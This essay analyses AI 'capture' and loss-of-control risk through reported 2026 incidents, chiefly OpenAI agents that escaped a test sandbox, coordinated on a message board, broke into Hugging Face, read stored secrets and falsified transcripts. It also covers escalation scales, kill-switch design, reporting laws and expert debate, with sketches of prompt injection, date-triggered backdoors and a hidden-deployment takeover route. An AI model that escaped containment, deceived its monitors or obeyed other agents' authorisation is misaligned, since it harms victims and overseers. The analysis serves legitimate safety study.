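Captured systems are harder to conceal when there are more of them, as with collusion among many independent AIs, and when they must stay hidden for longer. If each of 100 systems has a 1% chance a month of giving the scheme away, the chance that all of them stay hidden for a year is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. A sudden takeover by a large population of captured systems therefore looks unlikely, unless people who find one treat it as an isolated fault, as OpenAI's responders nearly did with the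 June alert.

Coordination may be the easiest condition to meet, because the systems might not need to communicate with each other. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that a date in the prompt can switch a model's behaviour, so copies with the same hidden rule could all act on the same day. An attacker who controlled a shared update channel could also reach many systems at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many organisations took days to recover.

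People can sometimes stop even very fast events if they have decided in advance how to respond. Eisenpress mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. The regulators' joint report describes how a prewritten rule automatically halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price then steadied and began to recover. No person could have made the decision to halt trading in time. It helped that the exchange controlled all trading in the contract, whereas no one controls every computer on which a captured AI might run.

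### When a slow build-up turns fast

The gradual and sudden views partly overlap. Christiano and Kasirzadeh both allow that a slow decline could end suddenly. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, often cited as a sudden scenario, the AIs kill nearly everyone within hours, but only after people have spent years letting them build factories and robots.

The July attack, a small real example of rapid change, came about 60 days after the first note in OpenAI's software store. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* recounts that by late May the agents had also found a way to reach the internet from the store.

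Participation then jumped from about 20% to over 90% within hours. According to METR, an agent got its attack method working at about 04:40 on 11 July, participation was climbing steeply by 06:00, and by 16:00 most messages on the board were about the attack.

Mark Granovetter's sociology paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows why such turns are hard to predict. He imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs no others, one needs a single other rioter, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the next follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter had needed two, only the first person would have rioted. Anyone who had interviewed the two crowds beforehand would have found them almost identical.

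Granovetter's rioters respond only to how many others have joined, which fits the agents imperfectly. Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason, but the rush began when the board showed everyone at once that the attack worked. This makes a fast turn more likely wherever agents share a channel and want the same thing. The case also suggests that a network can look harmless for a long time because its agents haven't yet found anything worth doing together.

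There were warnings during the slow phase. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents at leading developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. On 26 June, an agent got administrator access to OpenAI's software store, eight days before the outage there. These signs pointed to cheating and poor isolation, but gave little indication that hundreds of agents would attack another company in July. Cotra, writing after the investigation in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get. That could be too pessimistic, since OpenAI disclosed another incident within two months, but more capable agents might leave fewer signs.

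### How long people took to notice

The time available to stop a takeover depends on how soon someone who can stop it understands what is happening. In 2026, reaching that understanding took anywhere from days to months.

| Incident | Began | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave notes in OpenAI's software store | 12 May | OpenAI starts shutting down the runs on 19 July | 68 days |
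| Agents post on DseWiki | 24 May | Addresses linked to OpenAI first visit on 21 June | 28 days |
| Claude agents get into three outside organisations during tests | April, for the earliest | Anthropic finds them in a review in late July | About three months |
| Agents probe and attack Hugging Face | About 9 July | Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July | About four and a half days |

The Anthropic and Hugging Face figures come from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Hugging Face acted fastest and was the only victim in the table that uses AI to defend itself. The Institute suggests that a less prepared organisation might have suffered more damage.

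These are only the incidents that came to light, so the true delays could be longer on average. But most of them began before July, when companies had less reason to look. In OpenAI's next serious incident, on 20 September, the delay was a matter of hours. An agent in training that should have been offline sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

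### A scale for warnings

A shared scale could help people agree on how worried to be before a crisis. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly proposed one in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The scale is modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and tracks seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe conduct.

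| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None of the seven behaviours, in research or in use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research and controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more of the behaviours in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
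| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

On 6 August the Institute put that summer's incidents at Level 2, which seems low by its own definitions. It found two of the seven behaviours in the Hugging Face case, which is a sign of Level 3, and three in a case reported by AISI, which is a sign of Level 4. In the AISI case, a Claude agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused and AISI found no resulting harm, so Level 4 would be too high if a case has to meet the whole description. Level 3 looks easier to defend than Level 2, especially since METR reported three weeks later that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

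The scale works best when loss of control develops gradually, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect it to. They also acknowledge that at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it. The Institute published its rating more than three weeks after the July attack had ended. A scale that relies on published incidents could not have warned anyone on the morning of 11 July, though the 44 incidents METR had already counted might have justified a higher rating, and more caution, in June.

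The scale would also miss many captures, since it looks mainly for an AI's own misconduct. An assistant that pays a supplier because of a planted note isn't scheming or protecting itself. A criminal could capture thousands of such assistants before the level rose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes the levels as a guide to when policymakers should intervene. But the levels don't assign anyone a duty, so a move from 2 to 3 would change nothing unless governments or companies had agreed beforehand how to respond.

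### What OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the July attack by immediately pausing research work in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. It also set a 30-minute deadline for alerting staff after its systems flag a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

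The September incident came about a month later, and staff took about five times as long to stop the run as the second deadline allows. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security improvements made after July were insufficient. OpenAI again halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned the model involved. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

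OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Persistence was also one of the causes OpenAI gave for the July attack.

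*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central halt system that OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job gets an identification number. When the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. Staff or an automated system can stop a job by withdrawing its permission, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails until it is working again.

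If everyone met the August deadlines, the longest wait between a concern surfacing and the model stopping would be about 61 minutes:

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds.

The halt takes up only about 1% of that time, so making it instant, as OpenAI hopes to, would save little. On 11 July, a 61-minute response starting at 04:40 would have ended by 05:41, before the number of attackers rose steeply. But this assumes that the concern surfaced the moment the method worked, and OpenAI got its decisive alert eight days later.

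Control Room may help more by making it less disruptive to act. Before July, stopping a suspicious job could mean interrupting a great deal of other work. A false alarm does less damage when a reviewer can stop just one job, and in the earlier example, making disconnection less disruptive was the change that worked fastest. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research jobs. OpenAI has separate means of taking down its public models, but neither these nor Control Room could stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

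OpenAI has also promised more caution at earlier stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release, and acknowledges that these requirements slow releases. OpenAI sets these requirements itself, so it can relax them if the delays become too burdensome.

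Stopping a system does not undo the damage it has already done. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates catastrophic incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Nothing done after an incident of the second kind would work, so preparing for one means investing immediately in limiting what an AI could attack. The CrowdStrike failure was of the first kind, and repairs still took far longer than the 78 minutes needed to withdraw the update.

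### Deadlines for telling the government

Laws now require some developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines suit a gradual problem much better than a sudden one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

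The July attack lasted less than three days, so a report filed after three days couldn't have stopped it. Such a report could still help governments and other companies prepare for the next attack.

The legal definitions may matter more than the deadlines. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists SB 53 among the laws and rules that now mention loss of control, but SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack hurt nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the falsified transcripts qualify, since the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short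 leash*, complained that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. Subramanyam co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, but neither bill is law.

OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, a day after it made the connection, so it would have met either state's deadline. It took much longer to acknowledge the wiki activity, about eleven weeks after the first visit from its addresses. If SB 53 had covered the wiki posts and the 15 days had started with that first visit, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face.

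## Is this a catastrophic risk or an ordinary security problem?

The incidents of 2026 were security failures, and ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the worst of them. Some researchers conclude that talk of a takeover is a distraction. Others worry more about what the agents did once the security had failed. The two groups mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how much it reveals about the next few years.

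### Bad sandboxes and agent "civilisations"

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the OpenAI incident as three secret "civilisations" of AI agents. One formed in OpenAI's software store during training and ended in early July, when staff rebuilt the store. Another attacked Hugging Face. The last began on 13 July, after agents running on a newer, more capable model found the old message board. By 19 July these agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring, and had administrator control of a research cluster. Patel considers this probably the most alarming part, and no outsider had investigated it when he wrote. An OpenAI researcher replied that the cluster was separate from the machines with access to the models' weights.

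According to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus responded that the incident was no "nothing burger", but he thought the story about civilisations risked turning an avoidable failure of security and governance into theatre.

When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, Marcus's *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* called for the industry to slow down or pause. Marcus also saw some reasons for calm, since OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public product has, and the system hadn't set itself a goal but "was just trying to cheat on a test". After fuller reports came out, he said in a PBS interview, Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that the agents' behaviour was alarming and the lack of oversight more so. He read out a line in which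 an agent called its own attack "arguably unauthorized", and said OpenAI should have had a system looking for statements like that.

OpenAI had such monitors, but MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that nobody was running them during these tests and that, by OpenAI's own account, they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, thinks basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. She adds that talk of autonomous agents suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models look powerful. An article on the legal site Lawfare similarly finds OpenAI's account more revealing than the attack, since the company didn't describe its failure as negligence or a misconfigured sandbox.

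The incident also involved a governance failure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity and set the limits of the outside investigation. Kahn cites policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who points out that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did the same after a crash.

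All this makes a strong case that the July accident was avoidable, but another is unlikely only if people actually prevent it. If ten companies each independently had a 90% chance of getting through a year without an escape, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. OpenAI wasn't the only company with incidents. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* counts four cases in which Anthropic's agents hacked other companies and one involving Meta's. It also reports that OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used library of code, though OpenAI calls their actions benign. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios count of incidents at several companies, most of which caused no known real-world harm.

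Marcus evidently thinks a problem can be both avoidable and serious. By 10 October, Marcus (2026) was comparing agents to cars with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, and arguing that companies should withdraw them until they can fix them. Someone can therefore regard the whole affair as a security problem and still want drastic measures.

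Cotra drew a different lesson from the investigation in her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected a few agents to have broken out separately and gone looking for answer keys. Compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", she wrote. She means how far the incident had moved from those small cheats towards a takeover, along dimensions such as scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, rather than the probability of a takeover.

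On 30 August Cotra added that she had in mind a route through the AI company itself. Agents would set up a hidden deployment there, draw newer models into it and weaken the monitoring, while staff handed over more and more of their work. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up such a deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

Her comparison is a trained observer's impression, and the distance has no unit of measurement. The second half of the route could be much harder than the first. The July agents left more than 70,000 readable messages and seldom tried to hide anything from people, whereas a hidden deployment would have to fool people for months. Cotra replies that the agents weren't trying to fool people and could easily have done so if they had tried. That may be true, but the July records can't confirm it.

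In an essay written with AI assistance, the writer Venkatesh Rao suggests a useful experiment, which is to fix every security mistake OpenAI made and then give a large group of agents a safe shared message board and hard, separate tasks. If they organise themselves again, bad security would explain how the agents got out but not why they cooperated. Marcus and Khlaaf explain the escape very well, but their account does much less to explain why hundreds of agents with separate tasks adopted one another's projects. A better sandbox might contain that behaviour without removing it.

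### How quickly people hand over power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against expecting catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through the economy. Products spread slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it.

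Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. An AI can do great damage only if it has access to things that matter, and organisations have good reasons to deny that access to a system with no record of reliability. Organisations can also limit permissions, audit the system's work and install automatic cut-offs, and these safeguards don't depend on the model behaving well.

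For capture, this means that the most powerful positions should become available last. A hospital might let an agent book appointments for years before it lets one change drug doses. Someone who captured the booking agent could fill the waiting room with the wrong patients, and the hospital would learn from that before it let any agent change doses.

Drawing on decades of argument about environmental catastrophe, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also expects the new risks to look a lot like old ones and to have remedies readily available, but it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan is more dismissive. In Mounk's interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" popularized by films and compares it to an alien landing. He counts biological and perhaps nuclear war as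 real existential risks. A captured AI system could add to the first of these risks, though, by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it assumes that people decide how much power an AI gets. Hugging Face never gave OpenAI's agents access to its servers. The agents found credentials and broke in, using their hacking ability to gain power that nobody had agreed to give them. Slow adoption protects the hospital's drug system only if a captured booking agent can't hack into it.

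Adoption isn't slow everywhere, either. Kahn's newsletter links to a report that a major German bank let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers. Small permissions can also add up. Suppose a million firms each let a bookkeeping agent spend up to $2,000 without approval. An attacker who captured 2% of the agents would control

0.02 × 1,000,000 × $2,000 = $40 million,

though no firm had taken a large risk.

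Cotra's route also avoids most of the slow institutions. It starts inside AI companies, which have adopted agents faster than almost anyone. The pace of adoption would matter mainly at the end, because in her account the agents can seize real power only once governments and armies depend on systems the agents control. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning therefore applies well only to that last step.

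Kapoor and Narayanan have since updated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks.

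If that gap lasts, agents could become much better at capturing systems than at using them. Developers can train models very effectively to break into servers because success is easy to verify, since the agent either gets the file or doesn't. Running a captured company for a year without its staff noticing is open-ended, so it is harder to train for. This would make large but recoverable disruption more likely than a lasting takeover.

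The normal-technology view gives a good reason to doubt that captured AI systems will soon run the economy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could badly disrupt it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Backups, spare suppliers and staff who can still do the work by hand would be worth having even if Cotra is right.

### Whether the category is needed

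A critic can say that capture adds nothing to misuse and misalignment, which safety researchers already plan for. If a criminal captures an assistant, that is misuse. If another AI captures it, that AI is misaligned, and its developer should have dealt with the problem. The methods aren't new either, because security engineers have dealt with hijacked software and stolen passwords for decades.

One test is which precautions people would overlook if they never considered capture. The table gives a rough judgement.

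| Precaution | Planning for misuse | Planning for misalignment | Ordinary computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen users' requests for bad intent | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Test a model's aims before release | No | Yes | No |
| Record where each stored memory came from | Unlikely, as the user is honest | Unlikely, as the model's aims are fine | Yes |
| Cut an agent's powers while it reads a stranger's text | Unlikely | Partly | Yes |
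| Test agents from different companies together | No | Sometimes, for collusion | Rarely |
| Agree who cleans up files that several companies share | No | No | Usually only inside one company |

The middle rows matter in cases like that of the printing firm's buying agent. People planning for misuse and misalignment miss such cases because they look for fault in the system or its users. The mill's agent was neither, and it had only sent a quotation.

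The category adds less in the middle rows, which ordinary security already covers. Kahn reports that many cybersecurity experts advise companies to treat agents much like potentially rogue employees, by limiting their access and watching the network for suspicious activity. That advice works whether an agent misbehaves because of its training or because a stranger has redirected it. Computer security is weakest in the last two rows, since most security teams are responsible for only one organisation's systems. National response teams coordinate some repairs between companies, but they weren't set up to trace an instruction through the memories of other people's assistants.

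Responsibility can also be split so that no party has enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose the mill's agent planted the line without being asked to, and the printing firm overpaid by $40,000 in a year. The mill can say that it never gave such an instruction. The firm chose to let an agent read quotations from strangers, the model's developer had warned that prompt injection was an unsolved problem, and the company that wrote the surrounding software had only passed text along. If each of the four expects to bear a quarter of the loss, a $15,000 safeguard would save each of them only $10,000, so none has a financial reason to buy it alone, even though it would save the group $25,000 after its cost.

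Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* similarly argues that liability rules, which depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, work badly when the cause lies in thousands of interactions between agents. It also criticises the European Union's AI Act for evaluating models one at a time, much as regulators once examined individual banks and missed the danger in the financial system. Marcus wants companies that ignore good practice to be liable, even criminally, for the harm they cause. The proposal would suit the July attack, in which one company ran every agent, but it would need more work in the mill's case, where a court would first have to decide whose practice was bad.

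Thinking about capture helps people identify precautions that existing plans miss. But adding a separate figure for capture to estimates of the risks from misuse and misalignment would count many of the same disasters twice.

### Whether the captor would be dangerous anyway

To take over thousands of well-defended AI systems, an outside AI would have to be exceptionally good at hacking or persuasion. An AI with those skills wouldn't need the captured systems. It could empty bank accounts or rent computers itself, and people would already be in serious trouble. On this view, worrying about capture distracts from the real task, which is to avoid building such an AI or to keep it under control.

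This is probably right about a superintelligence, for which captured assistants would be one useful tool among many. It is less convincing about weaker captors, because capturing a system can take very little skill. The supplier in the invoice case did it with one sentence. A self-spreading text can capture systems without a skilled agent directing it, and an attack discovered by one skilled person may work on many systems that share a model.

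A captured system also has access that its captor lacks. An AI that can't break into a bank might still be able to mislead a company's payment agent, which the bank already trusts.

Having more copies of an agent also increases the risk, even if they don't work as a team. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, quotes a description of the laboratory worm built by Guan and colleagues. When one copy of the worm fails to break into a machine, other copies try, each with a fresh line of reasoning, until one gets in. If each attempt had a 6% chance, the probability that at least one of forty independent attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. At one attempt an hour, a single agent would need nearly two days to make forty attempts, while forty copies would need an hour. A security team that takes a day to respond could interrupt the single agent, but the forty copies would already have finished.

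Pooled abilities go further than this, since agents that share discoveries can build on one another's work. Crawley and Tanaka model this possibility, and if they are right, a population could be dangerous even though none of its members is. The July incident gives this some support. Rao reports that METR judged comparable agents working alone unlikely to have reached some of the group's milestones. But one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and also got the server to reveal private data, which suggests that the individual agents were already quite dangerous before the board brought many more of them into the effort.

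The objection therefore looks strongest for lasting loss of control, because an AI that could hold thousands of captured systems against determined defenders for years would be alarming even without them. It mostly fails for large but recoverable disruption, because an ordinary criminal or a piece of text could capture the systems.

### Whether the agents have to want anything

People who object to words like "join", "merge" and "sacrifice" think they make a text predictor sound like a conspirator. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues this in detail. He describes an agent as a simple program that repeatedly gets the next action from a language model and carries it out. The model's written reasoning, he says, may be a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Models are also trained on science fiction about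 AI running amok, and produce more of it when a prompt mentions that they are AI. Newport considers it close to malpractice to present selected lines of such reasoning as evidence of malicious intent.

Newport first explained the swarm as programs that launch helper programs to keep their prompts short. He corrected this on 1 September, after learning from METR's report that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. The correction weakens his account somewhat, because helper programs are supposed to work together and the ExploitGym agents were not.

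Others worry about the practical effects of the language. In Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the economist Christian Catalini argues that the language directs attention to the wrong problem, since researchers in a race have strong incentives to neglect security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adds that it could lead people to conclude that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. Patel replied that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words for intention and collaboration. He also said that his main worry, that smarter models might manipulate the training of their successors, does not depend on the vocabulary. Kahn accepts the critics' point about OpenAI's accountability, but thinks the metaphor helps people without technical training understand the incident.

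Much of the argument about capture holds whichever side is right, because capture doesn't require an AI system to have intentions. A line of text can hijack an email assistant by changing what the model does next, and a worm can spread through agents that have no interest in spreading it. Patching and quarantine would work the same way, and a company would suffer the same loss whether or not anyone had meant to delete its files.

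Absorption also requires that the agents' actions depend on what other agents write. Rao retells a case from OpenAI's report in which one agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and harmful. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. The first agent may not have believed anything in a deep sense, but its conduct changed after a message from an agent with no right to authorise anything, and that is enough for a network to redirect its members.

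Rao distinguishes three kinds of autonomy that the debate tends to treat as one. The agents clearly planned for themselves and to some degree organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own. He also suggests testing whether an agent's written reasoning matters by changing it, holding everything else roughly fixed, and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Reasoning can matter in this sense even when it is false. The July agents wrongly believed in a strict scorer, and that belief shaped days of work by hundreds of agents.

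A reader's comment under Newport's post defends the everyday words on similar grounds. If the agents "believed" that a scorer would check their methods, then agents without that belief should have done much less to hide what they did. Researchers could test this prediction, which is harder to reach by describing the agents as loops of text prediction, though that description is accurate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Taking this stance doesn't require believing that the system is conscious.

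The words do mislead when they imply extra claims. "Sacrifice" suggests a loyalty that might extend to any other AI, but agents that expected to fail anyway may only have been following a habit of teamwork from training. The difference matters for forecasting because loyalty to other AIs might be more likely than a habit of teamwork to persist among rivals. Rao proposes experiments that could help, such as removing the social vocabulary from the agents' messages, or telling them that the other agents are competitors, and seeing whether they still give up resources for one another.

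Rao also faults the people who expect a takeover. When the agents guessed correctly, some commentators counted it as evidence of dangerous reasoning. When the agents guessed wrongly about the scorer, commentators still gave them credit, because a well-designed test would have had the kind of scorer they guessed. If both outcomes count in favor of a theory, neither is much evidence for it.

The objection weakens the case for merger most, because merger, unlike capture, requires AIs with lasting aims. If AI systems turn out to have only the temporary goals that a prompt gives them, there would be no parties to make the deal in Dai's argument.
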